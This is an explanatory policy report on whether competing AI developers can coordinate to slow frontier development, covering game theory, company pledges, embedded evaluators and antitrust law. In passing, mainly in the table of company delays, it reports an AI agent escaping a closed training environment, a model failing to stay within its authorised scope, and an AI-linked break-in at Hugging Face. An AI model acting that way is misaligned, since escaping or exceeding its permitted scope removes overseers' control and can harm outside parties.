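Five factors make cooperation more likely: greater trust (a higher *p*), larger shared gains (a higher *a*), less exposure to a rival that cheats (a higher *b*), a smaller advantage from cheating (a lower *c*) and larger shared losses if nobody is careful (a lower *d*). In the earlier example of two developers with a shared danger of 1.5, each needed to put *p* above two-thirds. Raising *a* or *b*, or lowering *c* or *d*, by half a point would reduce that threshold to one-half.

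AI companies struggle to trust one another because they cannot see their rivals' unreleased models or check most of their safety work. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the rest of the industry might not adopt measures like its own, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Evaluators embedded in the companies could help if rivals believed their reports.

The shared gains could be large, because customers who trust AI agents with their systems will probably give them more work. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper by Askell and colleagues, gives the example of airlines, which all benefit commercially from governments' close attention to safety.

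A delay would hurt some companies more than others. Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI, while Google and Meta also have large advertising businesses, so losing the same amount of AI revenue would do Anthropic more harm. Compensating companies that specialise in AI for some of that loss could make them more willing to delay before their rivals do.

It is harder to judge how much a company would gain by cheating. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the paid market for long. But as Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's business plan centres on recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this will see a large advantage in being ahead when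 such improvement begins.

Large shared losses can lead an industry to cooperate. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The Hugging Face break-in has made it easier to imagine AI suffering a comparable loss of public trust. But after such an incident, other companies may blame the one responsible unless they think their own systems could do the same.

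### How the instruments work, and how companies could evade them

**Common safety standards** make every company bear a similar cost. They work best as a condition for entering a market. The European Union restricted lead solder, for example, so a manufacturer could not undercut its rivals there by continuing to use it. An AI company could evade a standard by giving assessors misleading evidence or, if the standard covered only products for sale, by using an unsafe model only internally.

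A company could also meet a safety standard and put more of its remaining resources into the race. In Gan's model, if every laboratory must use 25 per cent of its compute for safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent. But the laboratories also raise the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which leaves no compute for customers and cancels part of the safety benefit. A safety standard may therefore need to be combined with a limit on the pace of development.

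Industry standards also seem to work better when a government backs them. Askell and colleagues report that INPO is generally considered more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. They suggest this may be because INPO has an agreement with a regulator that can impose meaningful penalties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how effective leading AI developers' voluntary safety measures are in the long term.

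**Mutual conditional pauses** commit each company to stop if the others stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Hassabis and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused. In the paper's model of two firms, a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow if the danger is high enough and each firm sees at once when the other stops. If the news arrives slowly, both may race until there is a disaster. Even when detection is fairly fast, each firm would rather stop second.

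A company could cheat on a pause by continuing to develop a model in secret. The longer it hides its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rivals respond, so outsiders would need access to unreleased models. The companies would also have to agree on who stops first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader may pause while the follower catches up, but a real leader might refuse.

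Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, so it gains less by neglecting safety. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but its owners' expected loss is only $10 billion. Victims may also struggle to trace the harm to a particular developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability can still help prevent the worst disasters, because smaller failures have the same underlying cause. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone, but the precautions a company takes to avoid lawsuits over smaller failures may also help prevent such a catastrophe.

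Compulsory insurance would turn an uncertain future loss into a regular premium, which could be lower for companies with better safeguards. But insurers would have to price risks that even developers struggle to measure, and could not cover the largest losses. A company might evade insurance and liability by moving risky work to a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent responsible.

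**Buyers' requirements** help careful companies win sales. A government or a large bank could refuse to buy any model that had not passed an outside test. Careless developers could still sell to everyone else, often for less. The Chinese company Moonshot offers a model at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Buyers' requirements also have little effect on models a company never sells.

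Profit-sharing reduces what a company loses by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a promise to share profits above some very high level, in a race where firms cut safety to improve their chance of winning. Under the formula in Gan's model, if three laboratories agreed to divide half of the winner's prize equally, the period would last 29 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. But the winner would have a strong reason to break the promise and might by then be powerful enough to do so. It could also take its winnings as market share or political influence instead of profit.

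*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would arrange for laboratories to share compute and data before any of them wins the race. The intermediary would charge them a fee to cover the added risk from faster progress, and it would exclude cheats from future deals. Exclusion would not deter a laboratory that expected to win before the next deal, which is presumably why the paper proposes starting early.

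Gan also considers what would happen if all laboratories immediately published what they learned about making models more capable. None could then get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, laboratories could keep their best findings secret or publish them late, and foreign rivals could use the findings that laboratories did publish.

### Whether safety sells by itself

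If customers paid enough extra for safety, careful companies would win the market without coordination. There is some evidence that safety has commercial value. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand and says that a failure could bring lawsuits, slower deployments and a loss of trust among business customers. Anthropic also received nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel, even though open models processed most of the text. Customers were willing to pay more for its models, but perhaps for their performance rather than their safety.

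Anthropic does not seem to think customers will pay for all the caution it would like. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz likewise concludes from the prospectus that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

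Customers may pay well for safety that protects them and that they can check. A bank wants an agent that keeps its data private, and would probably leave a supplier that leaked it. The bank has less reason to pay for a lower risk of harm to strangers, and could not easily check that the risk was lower. Buying a safer model also would not have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's test. Competition for customers could therefore make AI products reliable and secure for buyers while leaving everyone else at much greater risk.

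## What companies have promised and what they have kept

Customers pay for few of the precautions that protect other people, so companies that want more of them have had to promise them to the public or to one another. These promises are the best evidence so far on whether companies can coordinate without a law. By December 2026, several developers had delayed their own work at some disadvantage to themselves, but no two of them had publicly agreed on a limit that would bind both.

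### The Seoul commitments and the pledge Anthropic withdrew

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. But that same year its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly rejected an open letter asking for a pause, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026).

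Companies made their first large set of joint promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating which risks the company would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold.

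Most of the best-known signatories published a framework, although xAI's first version was only a draft. The promise to hold back a model was much weaker than it sounds, because each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The signatories agreed on no penalty for breaking the promise.

Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in 2023, when it pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish its safety plans and regular risk reports.

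Kaplan defended this change to Time by pointing to competitors racing ahead. If only the careful developers stopped, the careless ones would set the pace. Critics saw a retreat, and The Next Web listed the change as a weakening of Anthropic's safety pledge in a timeline of the company's contradictions. A promise to be careful only when comfortably ahead does not protect the public in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

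The new condition is not unreasonable, since a player in an assurance game should also hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same. But no rival had made a matching promise, and Anthropic could not be sure of its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly criticizes Anthropic's June offer to slow down only if every rival joined, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

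Anthropic still exercised some caution after dropping the pledge. It withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay. First, each frontier developer would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees', so they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

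Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders would confirm this. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. Current models are far more useful to study, and in his view even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

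Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others see what Anthropic is doing but does not slow it down. The two steps that would slow it down depended on competitors and governments. Amodei called joint pacing legally challenging and thought an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement was barely possible.

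### A waiting period for new models

The November sequel outlines a proposed American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or organisations they license would test it. The law would also require embedded evaluators and block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

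The most novel proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, so that people had time to study the new model first. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for work on alignment and security.

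To show when such a wait would matter, the table gives the number of models a developer could build in a year if it started each one only after the wait on the previous one was over.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

When each model takes 120 days, Anthropic's 14-day rule makes little difference. If AI shortened the work to a few days, a 90-day wait would still allow at most about four models a year, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. But neither rule limits how much better each model can be than the last. Developers could also keep working with the older model during the wait.

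Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety organisation, thinks the proposed waits are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so companies might continue as before, but with official approval.

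Anthropic's lobbying also casts doubt on the plan. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. The draft would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if a disaster was imminent, meaning damage above $1 billion or over 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws, although an Anthropic policy lead soon said that the company would revise that part. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of Amodei's essay but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation. Amodei has promised to make advocating his five principles one of his top priorities.

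### OpenAI's proposal for a shared yardstick

By 2026 Altman was much more open to a slowdown. In June he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In September he told staff that OpenAI might adjust its pace, possibly together with other laboratories, but conceded that some might refuse. In October he explained to employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

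On 30 November, the day Amodei's sequel came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human capabilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The main requirement for the first threshold would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

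Companies would need a common measure to apply such thresholds, and Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity alongside other evaluations. A language model reads a text in small pieces and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one-quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. If the probability were one-half, the perplexity would be 2, so a lower score is better. Unlike an exam score, perplexity remains useful after a model gets every question right.

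Perplexity would still be a difficult basis for an agreement. The score depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both and keep the text out of their training data. Developers also improve models after the initial training by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make them far better agents without lowering their perplexity. The other evaluations would have to detect those improvements.

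OpenAI published its own perplexity scores to help establish the measure, despite considering them competitively sensitive. But the joint limit that Altman and Brockman outlined lacks the parts that would make it binding. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they left out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

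### Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta

Hassabis called the direction of Amodei's September essay correct but thought the details needed work. Google has continued to release models. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development Amodei wanted to slow.

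Musk's support was more surprising because, as Berkowitz noted, he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. He only quoted the essay and added "Dario is right", which did not commit SpaceXAI to anything specific.

Meta was not one of the four companies that endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security as an example of a company acting alone. He was warmer about the White House Accord, calling it "a significant positive step" in a post included in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

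### The White House Accord

Trump signed the voluntary accord on 29 September with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It was the broadest joint commitment of the year. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its "four layers of controls and audits":

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
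- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". These meetings could become a place to negotiate limits. But none of the four layers limits what a company may train or how fast it may proceed.

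Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. According to the newsletter AI Central, the text is only 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and contains no deadlines, named auditors or consequences for breaking it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Two companies could therefore apply very different standards, and neither could easily show that the other had broken the accord.

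AI Central argues that the leading developers already had all four layers, so the accord required little change from them and could favour them over newcomers if it became law. The accord was a smaller promise than the one Amodei had made earlier that month. He had offered outsiders access like an employee's, while the accord requires only some independent assessment.

### Embedded evaluators at work

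Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators has gone furthest in practice. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

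Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the terms do not let Anthropic veto what the evaluator METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

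The companies had wanted more control than this. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had promised to match Anthropic's commitment, both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The conflict is hard to avoid because reviewers may need to know how a company trained a model to judge the risk, and the same details may be valuable to a competitor. Mowshowitz considers the commitments excellent but thinks neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised.

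METR had already begun work inside Anthropic in August, and its findings, published on 5 November, are the best test of the arrangement so far. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80 per cent of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. The finding was awkward for a company that had just called for a slower pace, and METR published it two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the analysis on trust.

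The number of evaluators is also small. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the internal documents. METR also lacks a bank regulator's power to punish the company it examines and can only publish its findings.

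Companies have not agreed on a common pace of development, so even a much larger team could not verify that Anthropic was keeping to one. METR could report that development had doubled in speed, but not that Anthropic had broken a promise by allowing it.

### Delays that companies chose for themselves

The clearest sacrifices of 2026 were decisions by individual companies. The table lists the main ones by OpenAI and Anthropic.

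| When | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | It considered the model too dangerous for the public |
| July | OpenAI | Training of one model involved in the Hugging Face break-in | To strengthen the test environment |
| August | OpenAI | Some task-based training of its latest models, for two weeks | Safety work after the break-in |
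| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had escaped from a closed training environment |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, until at least January | To improve security and alignment |
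| November | Anthropic | General release of some newer models | To get better at detecting misuse |

Inc. Russia reported OpenAI's July pause, and the Wall Street Journal was first to report the shelved release, on 28 September. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost" but gave no figure, though a rival could presumably use the time.

Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He attributes it to a higher standard of safety, not to any incident, and says Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of his announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence about the financial cost of caution, since index funds had to buy the shares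 that day and the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. The prospectus offers some reassurance because a company that lies to investors risks being sued. But securities law only penalizes Anthropic for misdescribing a delay and does not require the company to complete one.

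Anthropic also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. These releases, like Google's, show that the companies were still competing, but they are poor evidence of the pace of training. A model released in October may have finished training months earlier, so a slowdown that began in September might not affect releases until 2027.

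### Beginning to coordinate, or unable to

One can read this record as the start of coordination. Altman dismissed a pause in 2023 but was proposing shared limits by 2026. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators on the day Amodei announced it, then published a sensitive measure of its own progress for others to use. Developers in an assurance game would sensibly start this way, by making their work more visible to rivals before accepting limits on it.

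The less hopeful reading is that companies cannot bind one another. Anthropic abandoned its main promise to pause when it thought competition had made keeping it too great a disadvantage. When the companies finally signed a joint document, they left out the pace of development, which several of them had said was the problem. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that OpenAI was still making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

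So far the companies have coordinated a little on openness and not at all on pace. A company gives up some secrecy when it admits evaluators, but it can lose customers and fall behind its rivals when it slows down. So it is not surprising that OpenAI quickly followed suit on admitting evaluators and that no company has publicly matched a rival's delay. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies will sometimes accept a real loss for safety, but they weren't coordinated, because neither company paused in the expectation that the other would too.

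Less than three months passed between the September essay and December, which gave competitors very little time to negotiate. It would be a better sign if a second company postponed a training run because Anthropic had done so, and let outsiders confirm the dates. If Anthropic extended its own delay in January while Google carried on, that would be admirable, but the companies would be no closer to a common rule.

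## Whether competing companies may lawfully agree to slow down

No company has publicly matched a rival's delay, and part of the reason may be legal. Antitrust law, which protects competition, generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. The law firm Holland & Knight notes in its analysis of pacing agreements that Amodei suggested in his September essay that the government might have to waive antitrust rules for some forms of coordination.

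A company may lawfully slow down on its own or follow a rival that has slowed down, as long as the two have no agreement or understanding to do so. The legal risk begins when companies make commitments to one another, but players in an assurance game need some such commitment before they can safely hold back. Even a public offer to stop if rivals stop could be legally risky, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated similar offers about prices as invitations to collude.

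### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are unlawful in themselves, or "per se". Rivals may not fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output when the restriction is the whole point of the agreement. A court that puts an agreement in this category doesn't examine its effects, and good intentions are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If two laboratories built a safety test together and agreed to keep its questions secret, a court would probably apply this more lenient rule, because the secrecy serves a useful joint project.

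A joint slowdown can look like a restriction of output. If three laboratories agree to wait 90 days before releasing their next models, customers have less to choose from in the meantime, and each laboratory escapes some competition from the other two. Holland & Knight thinks companies that promised to fund safety research together, while each set its own timetable, would be in a much better legal position than companies that promised to slow down together.

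Safety is a weaker defence for such an agreement than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The case for agreeing to slow down could fail for the same reason, since it also rests on the idea that competition makes people careless.

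The companies would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. They could say, for example, that businesses will buy more AI agents once they can compare them on a trusted test. This argument works well for an agreement to use a common test but poorly for an agreement to delay.

The Justice Department can prosecute members of a cartel, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. Company lawyers may therefore advise against even an agreement they think a court would probably allow. No court has yet ruled on a pacing agreement, so they can rely only on older cases.

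The European Union has a similar rule, and an American exemption would not protect companies from a case under it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. An agreement is exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in connection with pricing software, that even without a formal agreement the Commission can act against looser coordination or an exchange of information.

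### From shared warnings to agreed release dates

The table ranks some possible agreements by their likely risk under American law.

| Agreement | Example | Likely risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities | One laboratory warns others of a trick that defeats safeguards | Low | The warning may reveal product plans |
| Common test standards | All measure in the same way whether a model can help make a biological weapon | Fairly low | The standard may shut out a rival |
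| Shared evaluator | One organisation inspects several laboratories | Moderate | It may carry secrets between them |
| Agreed thresholds | Nobody releases a model above a certain capability without certain safeguards | High | Rivals jointly limit what each may sell |
| Agreed release dates | Nobody releases a new model before March | Highest | Rivals directly restrict output |

The legal risk rises as companies move from sharing facts about a danger to discussing decisions about their products. A legal analysis published by Mondaq compares warnings about attacks and model vulnerabilities to the cybersecurity information that companies already share. It considers discussions of capabilities, training investment and release timing much closer to being unlawful. An agreement also becomes riskier if it excludes some competitors or lasts longer than the danger requires.

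A threshold is legally safer if the companies agree only on how to run the test and each decides for itself what to do with the result. But this removes much of the assurance that a careful company wants. The company would know how a rival's model had scored, but the rival could release the model anyway.

A shared evaluator could pool confidential information from competing laboratories. According to Mayer Brown, two federal appeals courts recently asked whether pricing software did this with competitors' information. An evaluator would carry less legal risk if it kept each laboratory's plans separate and reported only whether that laboratory's safeguards were in place. The race model described earlier also supports this precaution on safety grounds.

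Fear of antitrust law may already be preventing fairly harmless cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it at all.

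The people who wrote the article are not neutral, since their Law Reform Institute advised the sponsors of a bill to change the law. They also concede that competition and personal rivalries may keep the companies from cooperating. But one of their examples is hard to dismiss. The government has asked developers for a voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models before release. Several developers might be willing to allow more time, but only if their rivals did the same, and agreeing to do so could look like an agreement to delay release.

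### Routes to a lawful agreement

Companies can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The answer often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent security problem but might be acceptable for a long-term agreement on testing. A favourable letter does not stop customers or state governments from suing, though a court may find it persuasive.

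The agencies could also publish general guidance. In April 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They were referring to technical details, such as the signs of an attack, and not to prices, output or business plans. A similar statement on AI could reassure companies that want to share vulnerabilities, but it would offer little guidance on a joint slowdown unless the agencies went well beyond the 2014 statement.

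In late 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. They were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research ventures and standards organisations. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and if they have notified the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. But a standards organisation's protection does not cover the companies taking part in it. The Act also generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, so it would do little to protect an agreement to pause training.

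A congressional exemption would give much stronger protection because it would also cover private lawsuits. The 2014 statement had left enough doubt that Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later. That law does not cover most of the new AI risks. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026, although the House has voted to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

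In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill with a similar exemption for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about serious risks, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control over AI. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model's training or release solely to reduce those risks.

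Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any joint delay, but would not need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that other purposes played no more than an insubstantial part. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase overall risk, for instance by letting a hostile country catch up.

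The annual defence bill could also include an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. By early November, the full Senate had not begun to debate the bill.

A government order would make an agreement between companies unnecessary. If a law requires every developer to wait 60 days before using a new model, a developer that waits is obeying the law. Informal encouragement from officials would not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved their conduct, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The signatories of the White House Accord should therefore be careful about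 what they agree on when they meet to set safety standards, even though the president also signed the accord.

Competing companies may, however, campaign together for a law. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had lobbied for laws against their trucking competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully draft a limit on the speed of AI development together and ask Congress to impose it on both of them, as long as they did not follow it by agreement before it became law.

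### The dispute of autumn 2026

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei described a narrower request, for a waiver covering certain kinds of safety conversations.

The phrase in Law360's headline comes from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said on 15 September, meaning the companies might be protecting themselves from new competitors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson has since opened an investigation into several leading AI companies and become a vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence. A laboratory that wants the FTC's advice may therefore have to ask an agency that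 is investigating it.

Two Biden-era officials also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous or untested products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also thought existing law was sufficient, but invited any frontier laboratory with a specific concern to meet and discuss it. Bloomberg reported that the department was considering new guidance.

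Even if these officials are right about shared warnings and tests, they may not be right about a slowdown. In the remarks Mondaq collected, no official promises that companies may lawfully agree on a pace of development. Supporters of pacing disagree with Kanter's view that companies have no need to coordinate. They think competition puts a company that is cautious alone at too great a disadvantage, and existing product laws may not help until after the harm is done.

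Private lawyers are similarly divided. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E, writing for Law360, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about waivers suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026), most of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One of them argued that the 1978 engineers' case may prevent agencies and courts from accepting safety benefits as a justification for reduced competition. If so, guidance would do little to protect a joint slowdown, and only Congress could make one reliably lawful.

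### The case that pacing is a cartel

Opponents of an exemption suspect that the leading companies want less competition and are using safety as an excuse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this argument most fully. It argues that frontier developers spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and that if all of them slowed down, each could spend less without fear of being overtaken.

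Regulation could meanwhile keep out new competitors. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. The American Conservative suggests that open models, which are often cheaper, may be the real target. An international agreement that slowed Chinese developers would remove another source of cheap competition.

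The article compares Amodei's plan with older American cartels. During the Depression, Gerard Swope of General Electric proposed trade associations that would keep prices high with the government's help. Railways had earlier lobbied to be required to publish their rates, which made it harder for cartel members to offer secret discounts. On this view, embedded evaluators would similarly expose any AI company that broke the agreement by going faster.

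The article also questions whether the evaluators are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article reports that some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article also warns that dependence on a few companies could leave the public less able to defend itself. Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the July attack because their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model.

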